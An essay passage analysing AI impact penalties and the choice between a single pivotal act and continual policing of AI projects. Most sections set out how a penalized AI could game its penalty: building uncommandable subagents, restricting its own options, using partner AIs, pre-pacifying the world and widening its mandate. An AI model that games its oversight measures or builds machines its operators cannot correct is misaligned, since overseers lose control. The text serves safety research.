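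On its way, the subagent passes beside the red button and could press it in one move. A incurs no penalty for this, because the formula measures how soon A could get the button pressed, and A is still 8 turns away. This works only if A can't command the subagent. If A could order it to go south and it would obey, A could get the button pressed in one turn, and A's measured ability would jump. A therefore programs the subagent early, makes the program hard to change, and attaches the subagent's legs last.

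The subagent is programmed to do nothing until it sees that A is not heading for the red button, and then to do what it likes within certain limits. Doing nothing at first keeps A's measured ability constant, because the formula assumes that A does head for the button. The limits are necessary because the subagent can't press the red button without causing a penalty. If it were on its way there, A could achieve the additional goal just by waiting. The designers wanted to stop A from becoming able to press the button, but the penalty now stops the subagent only from actually pressing it.

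This would allow a protective AI to leave behind a machine that can shut down every computing center in the world. The AI's measured power need not rise, as long as the AI can't tell the machine what to do.

In an earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong gave the robot a way to become much more powerful. Any robot that reaches one of the glowing squares along a corridor can teleport from then on. The penalized robot zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest glowing square. If it can build a subagent, it builds one instead, and the subagent goes straight to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button.

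### Which baselines a subagent defeats

The stepwise inaction baseline is the most vulnerable. Under it, A incurs no penalty in any turn when it does nothing, so A can stay idle once the subagent is running. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and A avoids this by programming the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then whatever A wants. During those two turns, the subagent can't help or hinder A on its way to the red button, so A's measured ability doesn't change. After that, the subagent has no limits and may even press the button.

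Inaction rollouts, which forecast what would happen if A did nothing for a while, partly close this loophole. Since A also does nothing in reality after building the subagent, the subagent can't tell the forecast from reality and has to behave the same way in both. It then faces the same limits as under the initial-inaction baseline. If A did anything else in the forecasts, the subagent could preserve A's measured ability whenever A acted that way and do anything at all otherwise.

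A penalty on losing ability is harder to evade. In another version of the world, A starts 15 turns from the red button and can make the subagent mobile only by giving it A's own legs. A can then no longer reach the button, so its ability falls from *γ*^15 to zero. An independent subagent can't restore that ability. If the subagent stays away from the button, A's ability remains zero, and if it presses the button, no reward is left for A. But if the subagent obeys A, A avoids the penalty because it can still order the subagent to the button.

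Armstrong's conclusions depend on both the baseline and the quantity that the penalty measures:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Initial-inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever makes them | A subagent defeats it | It still works |
| Losses in the first AI's abilities | A subagent defeats it | It still works |
| Gains in the first AI's abilities | A subagent defeats it | A subagent mostly defeats it |

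In this world the starting-state baseline gives the same results as initial inaction, because nothing moves unless a robot moves it.

AUP penalizes both gains and losses in A's ability, so the subagent has to obey A just enough to keep that ability constant. For example, if A has given up its legs, the subagent could stay near the red button and take exactly 8 turns to press it when ordered. Armstrong compared this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. He thought subagents undermine AUP more than they undermine relative reachability, since AUP is supposed to limit an AI's power.

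The gridworld is an argument about which plan scores best, not an experiment with a trained agent. A real measure might use thousands of goals, and the subagent would have to keep the AI's ability to achieve each of them constant. Armstrong expected a capable AI to manage this, partly because the subagent would be intelligent too. The remaining penalty would also only have to be smaller than the penalty for doing the job directly.

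### Two AIs that each seem unnecessary

An AI can also avoid nearly all of the penalty if it and an equal partner back each other up, a flaw that Armstrong noticed. If the two AIs share the 60 units of policing, each measures its own impact as close to zero, because the other would do all the work if it stopped. The same is true if they share the decisive intervention, so the penalty would no longer affect which plan they chose.

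An AI without a partner could build one. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that builds a backup while carrying out its first order. The backup doesn't seem to add any impact, because the two AIs together take the same steps the first would have taken alone. By the time the second order arrives, the backup exists, so each AI regards itself as unnecessary. A policing system made of many identical machines would have this redundancy from the start, since its engineers would want a working machine to take over from a broken one.

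The laser that Armstrong and Levinstein describe relies on the opposite arrangement, because it misses unless both AIs do their part, and each assumes that the other is off. The measured impact of one AI therefore depends on how the work is divided and on what the AI assumes about its partner:

| How the AIs divide the work | Partner assumed to be running | Partner assumed to be off |
|---|---|---|
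| Either could do it alone | Almost none | Full impact |
| Both are needed | Full impact | Almost none |

Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. If this means that each AI calculates its impact as if the others were off, it works when one AI is a backup for the other, but not when both are needed. Two AIs could then police the world without a penalty by dividing every intervention into halves that are each useless alone. Armstrong and Levinstein called their suggestion a patch, and warned that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

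They also considered letting the laser's two AIs write programs for subagents that could move around and notice each other. Each AI would learn what low impact means while assuming its partner is off, and the subagent would apply the same concept when the partner was on. But a rule such as "if the partner is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" also counts as low impact while the partner is off. They knew of no easy way to exclude such artificial rules.

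Designers could instead compare the real world with one in which all the AIs had done nothing. The initial-inaction baseline automatically excludes a subagent that the AI built, since the subagent wouldn't exist if the AI had never acted. It doesn't exclude the actions of a partner that people built, or of a backup left over from an earlier order if the baseline restarts with each new order. To cover those cases, the designers would have to list everything that counts as a subagent. Armstrong pointed out that a subagent needn't be intelligent. A boulder that A sets rolling could serve the same purpose, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved with a different goal.

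### Making later work cheaper

One way to keep an AI from building a backup is to have it count, during the first order, how the backup will change the effects of later orders. But Yudkowsky saw that an AI adding up its impact across orders can reduce the total by changing the world early, so that its later work has less impact.

In one of his examples, an AI told to paint cars uses tiny machines that also quietly set up a weather-control system. The painting would still disturb the weather, as almost any movement does, but the AI's later actions would not. Such an AI might also steer its programmers toward requests with less impact. In more extreme cases, it might alter the programmers' minds so that they behaved as if it had done nothing, or spread through the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course.

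For a protective AI, the equivalent would be to make the world easier to police before policing it. Suppose an early campaign equips every large computing center with chips that the AI can switch off, and this reduces the impact of policing from 0.5 to 0.1 units a month. Policing for 120 months then adds 12 units instead of 60. If the penalty simply adds up impacts, the campaign followed by lighter policing is better than ordinary policing when the campaign's own impact is below 48 units, and better than the decisive intervention when it is below 28.

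A campaign that saves *s* units a month for *T* months reduces the total if its impact is less than *s* × *T*. The decisive intervention is the extreme case, in which no policing remains. The further ahead an AI counts impacts, the stronger its incentive to pacify the world as well as to intervene decisively. If it counted only one year at a time, it would accept the campaign only if its impact were below 4.8 units. But counting over a short period also reduces the measured impact of policing, as with the shorter epochs, and gives the AI less reason to avoid building a backup.

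Squaring each impact doesn't reliably remove the incentive. Ten years of ordinary policing adds 30 to the penalty. A campaign of 20 units adds 400 if the AI carries it out in one step. If the AI splits it into 40 steps of 0.5 units, the campaign adds 10 and the gentler policing afterwards adds 1.2, for a total of 11.2.

### Why an AI would restrict its own choices

In the *Subagents and impact measures* posts, Armstrong also showed that some penalized AIs would give something up to limit what they can do later. He called this time-inconsistency, because the AI expects its future self to choose differently than it would now.

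His example is another gridworld with a blue button to reach and a red button that determines the penalty. The short route to the blue button takes 8 moves and passes within 3 squares of the red one. The long route takes 46 moves and stays at least 7 squares away. The robot would have to move south to reach the red button, but suppose it can prevent itself from moving south for some number of turns. It incurs one penalty for losing that ability. It can then take the short route without further penalty, because coming closer to the red button no longer helps it get there. This scores better than taking either route without the restriction.

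The robot removes its option to go south only because the penalty depends on what it could do if it had a different goal. People who lock away their cigarettes expect to want one later, but the robot's actual goal never gave it a reason to go south.

Armstrong found that the starting-state and initial-inaction baselines create the same incentive as the stepwise baseline, so the incentive doesn't arise just because the stepwise baseline changes at every turn. It arises because AUP calculates what the AI could achieve by making the best use of its available actions, so the AI can change the result by removing some of them. Formally, a penalty that depends only on the state of the world doesn't have this flaw. In practice, the difference depends partly on how the situation is described, because "the AI can't move south" can be a fact about either the AI's actions or the world.

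Turner had proved in 2018 that AUP is consistent over time in a narrower sense. Under his theorem, an AI gives a plan the same score before and during the plan, provided that the impact unit stays constant. The theorem doesn't rule out a plan whose first step is to remove some of the AI's own options.

The subagent is a special case of this self-restriction, since A gives up control over a robot it could have built to obey. A protective AI would have the same reason to build policing machines it couldn't recall or reprogram. People who rely on the AI to correct those machines would then be unable to correct them either.

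### A single order for a lasting power

In an online discussion of task-based AGI, one participant gave an example of a pivotal command: "Give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future." In the example, the user also tells the AI to disturb the existing order as little as possible and to interpret the command as the user intends.

This task is bounded because the AI has finished once the user has the ability. But the user may then use that ability for years, so one decisive act by the AI is followed by continual policing by a person.

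How much impact the act has depends on the measure. If the AI looks only at the state of the world on the day it hands over the switch, it finds little change, because no project has stopped yet. If it forecasts several years, it also counts the shutdowns it expects the user to order. AUP counts only the AI's own abilities, but it counts them as soon as they exist. An AI that could use the switch itself would incur a large penalty, and it could avoid much of that penalty by building a switch it can't operate.

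Leaving aside the politics of giving one person such a switch, this is probably what the user wants. But the AI could also keep its penalty low by building a machine that decides for itself which projects to shut down and obeys nobody. The penalty doesn't favor the switch over this machine, so the AI's choice depends on the wording of the order and on its understanding of what the user meant.

### Turner's replies

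When Armstrong first raised the problem of subagents, Turner replied that AUP would penalize the AI whether or not it could control the subagent. If it could, its abilities would increase, and if it couldn't, the subagent would get in its way and its abilities would decrease. AUP penalizes both changes. Armstrong answered with gridworlds in which the subagent's program keeps the AI's abilities where they were. In reply to the teleporter example, Turner called the gap between an AI's measured and actual power the main remaining challenge in impact measurement.

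Turner argued that AUP gives an AI no general reason to stop other people from changing things. Its baseline changes as the world does, and it measures the AI's abilities instead of the world's distance from a fixed state. This addresses the worry about an AI that freezes the galaxies to keep them on course, but not the worry about a campaign that reduces the penalties for later policing, because the AI would incur those penalties for its own actions.

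Turner proposed a check called intent verification to deter early steps of this kind. It tries to directly enforce the "do nothing else" part of an order, which is how Naiff and Goel describe low-impact agency. Before each action, the AI estimates how well it could complete its task by the end of the epoch if it took the action and if it did nothing at that step. An action that doesn't improve its prospects incurs a prohibitive penalty of 1.01.

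The check works well for narrow tasks. A weather-control system doesn't help paint cars, so the AI wouldn't build one. The check should also catch the subagent in Armstrong's gridworld. The agent, A, could walk to the blue button itself, so a turn spent assembling a robot brings it no closer to the reward than a turn spent idle.

The check restrains an AI much less when its order is to prevent hostile superintelligence. Policing machines can watch thousands of computing centers at once, which the AI may be unable to do alone, so building them makes it more likely to succeed and passes the check. Pacifying the world or persuading people to leave the machines running passes for the same reason. More kinds of power help with a task when people state it more broadly.

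Turner acknowledged that the check also requires dividing plans into very small actions. A single large action could combine useful work with a step that only lowers the penalty, such as building a policing machine and locking the AI out of its controls. For this case he suggested a stricter rule, under which the AI would consider only actions that are best, or nearly best, for the task when impact is ignored, and would stop when the plan's impact became too large. But an AI that ignored impact would probably build policing machines too, and stopping halfway might leave behind machines that nobody had finished testing.

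In 2020 Turner proposed that AUP use the AI's own goal in place of the additional goals and penalize only increases in the AI's ability to achieve it. A subagent that held this ability down would also hold the AI back from its goal, so the AI would gain little by building one. For a protective AI, the new measure would directly penalize lasting power over computing centers, since such power makes the AI better at preventing hostile superintelligence. Critics objected that the measure ignores side effects that don't help the AI achieve its goal, such as a blackout in a city.

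The new version also leaves a loophole in timing. Suppose the AI programs a subagent to hold the AI back for one turn if the AI finishes building it on schedule, but not if the AI finishes a turn late. At each step, the AI then has the same prospects whether it keeps working or pauses for a turn, so it incurs no penalty for continuing. Once the subagent is running, the AI can avoid a penalty by doing nothing. Turner expected another change to solve this problem, as earlier changes had solved others, but he conceded that because it had survived all his revisions, there was some evidence that it was harder.

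## Mistakes and reactions under one large act and many small ones

The plan with the lower impact penalty can be the more dangerous one, because the AI calculates the penalty from its own forecasts. Suppose an AI wrongly concludes that a power company's computers are training a hostile superintelligence. If it expects shutting them down to cause little disturbance, the penalty is small even though the shutdown cuts off a city's electricity. The AI also incurs no penalty if it overlooks a real threat and does nothing, but that threat may destroy the world.

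### One decision that has to be right

A decisive intervention concentrates the risk in one decision. The operators can examine that decision for as long as the danger allows, but they may be unable to correct it afterwards. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) attributes nearly all the danger of advanced AI to the need to succeed on the "first critical try". He accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker AIs beforehand, but if a more powerful AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the error.

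The large act is also difficult to rehearse. Developers often train an AI by letting it fail at a task many times, but Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could not fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice. The AI would have to apply what it learned in safe, low-stakes settings to a situation it had never faced.

Policing also has a critical try if the AI can cause a catastrophe from its first month. Yudkowsky compared an AGI doing pivotal work to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working. A decisive intervention might require the AI's safety features to work for a few weeks, while policing would require them to work for years.

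### How a small monthly risk adds up

In a made-up example, a policing AI has a 0.1% chance each month of making a grave error, meaning one that people can't undo. If the errors are independent and nobody learns anything, the chance of at least one in 120 months is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 0.113

Ten years of policing carries about an 11% chance of a grave error, so it is safer than a decisive intervention with a 20% chance and more dangerous than one with a 5% chance. The chance from policing reaches 5% after about 51 months and 45% after fifty years.

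The AI's choice may not match this comparison. The impacts used so far are 40 units for the decisive intervention and 60 for policing. A penalty that simply adds up the impacts favors the decisive intervention even if its chance of a grave error is 20%, but a penalty that squares each impact before adding favors policing even if that chance is only 5%.

The figure of 11% also depends heavily on how the monthly risk behaves:

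| Monthly risk | Chance of a grave error in 120 months |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 11% |
| Halves every two years | 3.3% |
| Doubles every two years | 66% |
| Comes entirely from a possible hidden flaw | 7% |
| Stays at 0.1%, with a possible hidden flaw in addition | 20% |

If people learned from small errors, by finding out why the AI had interrupted a harmless project and correcting the cause, the risk might halve every two years. The total risk would then level off at about 3.5%, even if the policing never ended. But people who want to evade the AI can also learn something from each intervention about how it detects and stops them. If they learned faster than the operators, the risk would grow.

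For the fourth row, suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw, that the flaw would have a 1% chance of causing a grave error each month, and that there is no other risk. The risk in the first month is still 0.1%, but the total risk can never exceed 10%, because an AI without the flaw would never make a grave error. Time without a grave error is also some evidence that the AI is sound. After five years without one, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 10% to about 6%.

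The flaw in the last row is worse because it causes no small errors, but an AI that has it is certain to make a grave error at some point in the ten years. A 10% chance of this flaw, added to the ordinary risk, raises the total from 11% to 20%. Halving the ordinary risk every two years would reduce the total only to 13%, because people would learn nothing about the flaw from small errors. The same flaw could also ruin a decisive intervention. If it were certain to do so, the 10% chance of the flaw would raise an intervention's risk of a grave error from 5% to 14.5%.

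### Learning from small errors

John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes how engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. Wentworth argued that people will probably survive if this method can make AI safe, so those who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on cases where it fails. Policing through many small acts gives people many chances to improve the AI, but only if they can see its mistakes. Training that rewards the AI for results that look good could teach it to hide those mistakes.

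A later response, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction reliably. Its author still thought that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

Correcting a policing system can also introduce new errors. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one participant considered a system that watches for rogue AIs and shuts down the computers they run on. An imprecise detector would either shut down nearly everything or let rogue AIs through. A precise detector that nobody updated would have to correctly judge AIs that didn't exist when its engineers built it. If the engineers did update it, a rogue AI could attack them or tamper with the updates.

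Another participant suggested having people review every alarm, along with the network traffic that triggered it, before the system acted. This would catch some false alarms, but it would not help with threats that never triggered an alarm, which the system could miss even if nobody had hacked it.

### When no single decision matters much

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and care only about its average behavior over periods much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its training quickly or seize resources from people. Under these conditions, it may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before it does irreversible harm.

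Christiano stated the goal as a limit on the total loss, compared with an AI that always acts as people intend. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is:

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

Here *T* is the number of decisions, *ρ* is the largest loss any one decision can cause, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before people can retrain the AI on the results. The permitted loss grows with the square root of *T*, so four times as many decisions only double it, and the average loss per decision shrinks.

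For ten years of monthly decisions, √*T* is about 11. If no decision can lose more than 0.1% of everything at stake, and retraining takes three months, the limit is about 3.3% of everything at stake. If one decision can lose everything, the limit is about 33 times everything at stake, so it provides no guarantee.

Christiano wanted to separate finding a good objective for an AI from preventing catastrophes. Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for simple learning problems, and he gave informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks. One commenter later judged existing techniques good enough to consider the low-stakes problem mostly solved. Even if that is right, those techniques make policing safe only to the extent that it is low-stakes.

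False alarms may be low-stakes, because a project that the AI wrongly interrupts can usually start again. Missing a hostile superintelligence is high-stakes unless other defenses would stop it. An AI that can switch off any computing center in the world can also do enormous harm before the next round of retraining. A decisive intervention is inherently high-stakes, and there are no later decisions to average it with.

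Small errors can also add up to a large one. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to be made in tiny steps over thousands of days. AIs could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the steps, because "the situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces". The operators of a policing AI could approve every monthly report and still miss such a decline.

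### How people react to a planned pivotal act

In his first essay on the subject, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. He was writing about AGI developers who plan to use their AI to shut down all rival projects by force, and he counted hacking, threats and media campaigns as force, along with physical sabotage. Such a team would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would then avoid working with it. As the team grew, its members would start to distrust colleagues who seemed less committed to the plan.

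Critch expected that if the team did build a powerful AI, the team would feel pressure to act before its competitors could defend themselves or shut it down. That pressure would undermine the main advantage of a single decision, which is the time to examine it.

Competitors would also react. They would learn of the plan from former employees, among others, and would fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong. Critch thought this fear would make them race harder and take more risks. In his second essay, he adds that the team's own chief executive would have to worry about employing developers willing to sabotage other companies. One of those developers might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

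These are predictions, and Critch gave no example of a project that had failed this way. He believed that the successful AI laboratories of the time had no such plans. *Against racing to AGI* supports his concern about racing, arguing that a race would increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less effective. It also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If not, the winner might be unable to make a decisive intervention.

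No impact penalty would count the harm Critch described, because the people planning the project cause it before the AI acts. Even a baseline in which nobody managed to switch the AI on would include the plan and the fear it caused.

### Critch's alternative

Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably cause it. He denied that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore stop the others by itself. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI. He even favored developing devices that can destroy computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers were not the ones planning to build them.

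His second essay calls this kind of change a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions together produce a result that a single pivotal act would produce. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various states installed them on their own territory.

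Critch considered the process safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and more practical because nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people willing to attack everyone else. He did not claim that humanity would manage the necessary coordination. Once built, the immune system would be a form of continual policing, and a false alarm could destroy harmless equipment.

### Whether a process would be enough

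Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected the answer involved a world dictatorship. A process also has to finish in time, and Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to.

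Another participant in the discussion said "safer" can mean either that a project is less likely to cause a disaster or that a disaster from any cause is less likely. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, more steps and more institutions might make a careful AGI project less likely to cause a catastrophe but delay it until a careless project caused one. The participant added that a complicated plan can hide the part that protects the world, which makes its flaws harder to find.

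Critics of Critch's first essay doubted that outsiders would help. One objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade humanity to do it. Critch answered that people were finding it easier to imagine disasters in which powerful AIs attack computer systems or spread propaganda. He urged people not to support a pivotal act until they had reconsidered their belief that a group was impossible to persuade.

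The AI researcher who favored many layers of protection, as in a nuclear power plant, accepted that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. But he thought most safety comes from less heroic measures. Market incentives, for example, might lead developers to make AIs more reliable without any single event that looked important at the time.

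The researcher's opponent replied that people can't use a general rule to recognize when they are facing an exception. The opponent compared a pivotal act to a key made for a particular lock, and thought that discouraging people from discussing such acts would be a mistake even if there were only a 10% chance that humanity needed one.

The two sides were far apart. The opponent gave pivotal processes a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, and the researcher gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance. Both estimates were personal guesses, and neither resolves the narrower question of whether a process could stop every dangerous project before one succeeded.

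### The number of actions and the number of actors

Critch's objection was mainly to a single actor, whether a person, an institution or an AI, making the whole change alone. That is a separate matter from whether the change takes one action or many:

| | One large act | Many small acts |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | A company's AI disables every rival project | A company's AI spoils dangerous training runs for decades |
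| Many actors | Governments agree to shut down the largest computing centers on the same day | States and companies build and run an AI immune system in parts |

A company whose AI polices its rivals would face much of the hostility that Critch predicted, however small each intervention was, because every month the rivals would have reason to fear the next one. A joint shutdown by governments could be as abrupt as a company's attack, but it would give the companies less reason to fear one another.

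One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* complained that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that it would be easier to get all the major governments to carry out an effective pivotal act together. Critch answered that the commenter was judging the act without counting the harm done by intending it.

More actors can prevent some errors and cause others. Suppose that five institutions must all approve an intervention, and that each has an 80% chance of rejecting a bad one and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. If they judge independently, a bad intervention has only a 0.03% chance of passing, but a good one has a 41% chance of failing. If any of the five could intervene without the others' approval, a bad intervention would have a 67% chance of going ahead, and a good one would almost never fail. An impact penalty doesn't determine which voting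 rule to use, so people would have to decide whether they were more worried about allowing a bad intervention or missing a good one.

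## How the choice changes the risk of mission creep

Mission creep is the gradual widening of a protective AI's mandate beyond the danger that prompted it. Suppose people order an AI to prevent hostile superintelligence. Twenty years later, it also blocks medical research that might help a dangerous project and suppresses articles about how its monitoring works. This can happen even if the AI avoids every grave error.

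Scholars of law and technology study function creep, which is closely related to mission creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity." Each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does, but the system ends up doing a different kind of task. The term is also an accusation, and Koops argues that critics who use it are pointing out a qualitative change that people need to debate.

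If computers become so cheap that an AI has to watch offices as well as data centers to prevent the same danger, its reach grows without any change in its mission. Mission creep begins when the AI uses its access to the offices for something else. An impact penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures the size of a change and not its purpose. Half a unit of impact on a newspaper adds as much to the penalty as half a unit on a dangerous training run. The penalty can restrain mission creep only indirectly, by discouraging activity of every kind.

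### How continual policing widens

A policing AI needs standing powers, and it may have little reason to give them up. Suppose that gaining access to a network of computing centers has an impact of 2 units, and that the AI needs the access for 30 interventions over ten years. Under AUP with a stepwise baseline, returning the access adds another 2 units, so gaining and returning it for every intervention would add 120 units, while keeping it throughout would add only 2. An initial-inaction baseline reverses this incentive because the AI incurs 2 units for every month it holds the access. Holding it for one month per intervention adds 60 units, while holding it for all 120 months adds 240.

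Human institutions also tend to keep and extend their powers. Koops connects function creep with ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to reverse, and with policy spillovers, in which a measure spreads from one area to another. Dekkers, in *Technology driven crimmigration?*, studies Dutch migration control, where authorities increasingly link their technologies and migration control seems to be merging with crime control. *Creep and normalisation* (2014) describes how the extraordinary powers that states adopted after September 11, 2001, spread into areas of criminal justice where they were not meant to apply.

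An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems work, because one of their core features is that functions can be added. If so, a carefully worded mandate will do little to restrain an AI with general access to the world's computers. Designers might do better to give it tools with only one use, such as a switch that can pause a training run but can't read or copy any data.

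The definition of a threat can stretch too, and an impact penalty may help to stretch it. Suppose a project has a probability *r* of ending the world, and stopping it has an impact of *x*. With an allowance of *A*, the AI intervenes when:

*r* > *x* / *A*

In the made-up example, each intervention has an impact of 2 units. If the allowance is 50, the AI ignores any project with less than a 4% chance of ending the world. But once it has standing access to most computers, it may be able to stop a project through an intervention with an impact of only 0.2 units, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%. If ten times as many projects exceed the lower threshold, the AI interferes with ten times as many for the same total penalty, even though its orders haven't changed. If the impact of each intervention were small enough, almost any research on computers could exceed the threshold.

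The shape of the penalty changes how fast the threshold for intervening falls as interventions become gentler. If designers square each impact, making interventions ten times gentler lowers the threshold a hundredfold. If they add a fixed penalty of 1 unit per intervention, the threshold can never fall below 1/50, or 2%, however gentle the interventions become. A fixed penalty keeps the AI from pursuing trivial threats, but it also makes the AI ignore a real danger that it considers unlikely.

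Under a renewed baseline, each expansion of the AI's mission becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the AI extends its monitoring every month, first to smaller data centers, then to universities and eventually to home computers. Each extension is lasting and has an impact of 1 unit. After 120 months, the world is 120 units from where it would have been without the AI, but the last extension adds only 1 unit to the penalty, like the first.

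The initial-inaction baseline penalizes a lasting extension in every remaining month, so it discourages early creep much more than late creep. Over the ten years, an extension in the first month adds 120 units, while the same extension in the last month adds 1. If the designers restart the baseline at each new epoch, everything the AI gained in the previous epoch stops adding to the penalty.

If an impact budget refills, the AI may use all of it even when its task requires less. Suppose the designers set a hard limit of 6 units a year, which is exactly what policing requires at 0.5 units a month. Governments then improve their own defenses, and policing requires only 3 units a year. The AI has no reason to save the other 3, so it can use them against lesser threats for even a tiny gain in safety. If the designers let it carry unused units forward, it could save enough for the 40-unit decisive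 intervention in the fourteenth year. A limit that shrank with the danger would avoid both problems, but someone other than the AI would have to judge how large the danger still was.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a policing AI with a limited mandate. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would keep dangerous technologies in check while people worked out how to create a far more powerful AI with good results, and then it would leave.

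The AI's goals would include a strong inhibition against changing those goals or rapidly changing its intelligence, and another against doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a period Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. These rules restrict the AI's purpose and time in power, and they require a form of consent. An impact penalty does none of these things, but it would limit the amount of change the AI causes, which the rules don't.

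The mandate is very broad. Besides guarding against dangerous technology, the AI would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common resources. It would also prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. That rule leaves much room for mission creep, because each added goal gives the AI more to protect. The AI might treat a harmless new encryption method as a threat, for example, because it made surveillance harder.

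In the discussion of David Althaus's post *LINK* (2011), a critic pointed out that an AI could keep its goals and still drift, because the world would change and so would the definitions the AI used to understand it. The critic also doubted majority opinion as a test, because the AI could divide an objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces, and people might come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. The critic did not see listening to suggestions as a safeguard either, because people could persuade the AI to adopt a worse interpretation of its goals as well as a better one.

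The promise to hand over power conflicts with the duty to block threatening technology. The more intelligent successor would itself be such a technology, and people would need to research and prototype it before it could take over. Another participant suggested that the AI would probably block only unauthorized work. That removes the conflict, but whoever authorizes the work then controls whether the AI ever hands over power.

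Goertzel wrote that if people still had no solution after 200 years, one obvious possibility was to launch the AI Nanny again for another couple of hundred. A third participant in the discussion compared this with the British income tax, which began as a temporary measure in 1842, expires every year and has been renewed every year since. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), covers both a temporary guardian and one that holds back more powerful AI forever.

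A fixed term can be too long as well as too short. If people found a solution after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which Goertzel thought acceptable because life under the guardian would be pleasant. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that someone might notice a fatal flaw in the plan soon after the AI took charge, when nobody could undo the mistake.

*Nanny AI*, a reference article, summarizes a more general objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making such an AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of building an AI that is reliably friendly to people. Goertzel thought the guardian would be much easier to build because it wouldn't have to keep its goals while radically improving itself. But restrictions on its mandate help only if the AI interprets them correctly for 200 years, and getting an AI to do this is a large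 part of the problem people wanted more time to solve.

### How a single act can grow or recur

A decisive intervention can widen in scope before it begins, because its planners want it to last. Suppose the world needs protection for 240 months. The 40-unit intervention lasts for 120 months, while a larger one of 60 units also closes chip factories and restricts research, and lasts for all 240. Doing the smaller intervention twice would have an impact of 80 units, and policing would have an impact of 120, so an AI that simply adds up impacts chooses the larger intervention. An AI that squares each impact before adding would prefer two smaller interventions (3,200) to the larger one (3,600), but would prefer policing to either.

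Uncertainty adds to this pressure, since planners who don't know how long the effect will last may enlarge the act to be safe. People with other worries may also ask them to address engineered diseases or cyberweapons. This expansion is easier to notice than mission creep in a policing AI because it appears in one plan that people can review before anything happens. Reviewers can ask whether each part helps prevent hostile superintelligence and reject the parts that don't, though they may still approve too much.

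The act may also gain less time than its planners hoped. In an online debate, one participant described an AI, authorized by the UN Security Council, that permanently stops every competing project. Pressures that don't come from competitors still force a global electorate to choose the goals of a sovereign AI very quickly. One of the options has a hidden flaw that would lead humanity to die out over a few dozen generations, and the voters might not find it in time.

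A critic replied that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal by definition. Others answered that a pivotal act only has to greatly improve the odds. One of them added that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. Operators could therefore sincerely plan a single act and find out only afterwards that they needed another.

If the protection fails, the AI's next choice depends on when it fails. Suppose the world needs 120 months of protection and the 40-unit intervention stops working after 60. Policing the remaining 60 months would add 30 units and a second intervention would add 40, so an AI that simply adds up impacts starts to police. If the protection fails before month 40, policing the remaining months would add more than 40 units, so the AI repeats the intervention. If the AI had initially seen more than a 50% chance of needing a second intervention,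 the expected total from intervening would have exceeded the 60 units from policing all 120 months, and it would have policed from the beginning.

A second intervention may also be easier than the first. The AI already has the machinery and knows where the computers are, and people have seen it act. If these advantages reduced the impact of the second intervention to 10 units, the AI would prefer it to policing whenever more than 20 months remained. A series of such interventions would amount to continual policing at long intervals.

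### Operators who keep the tool

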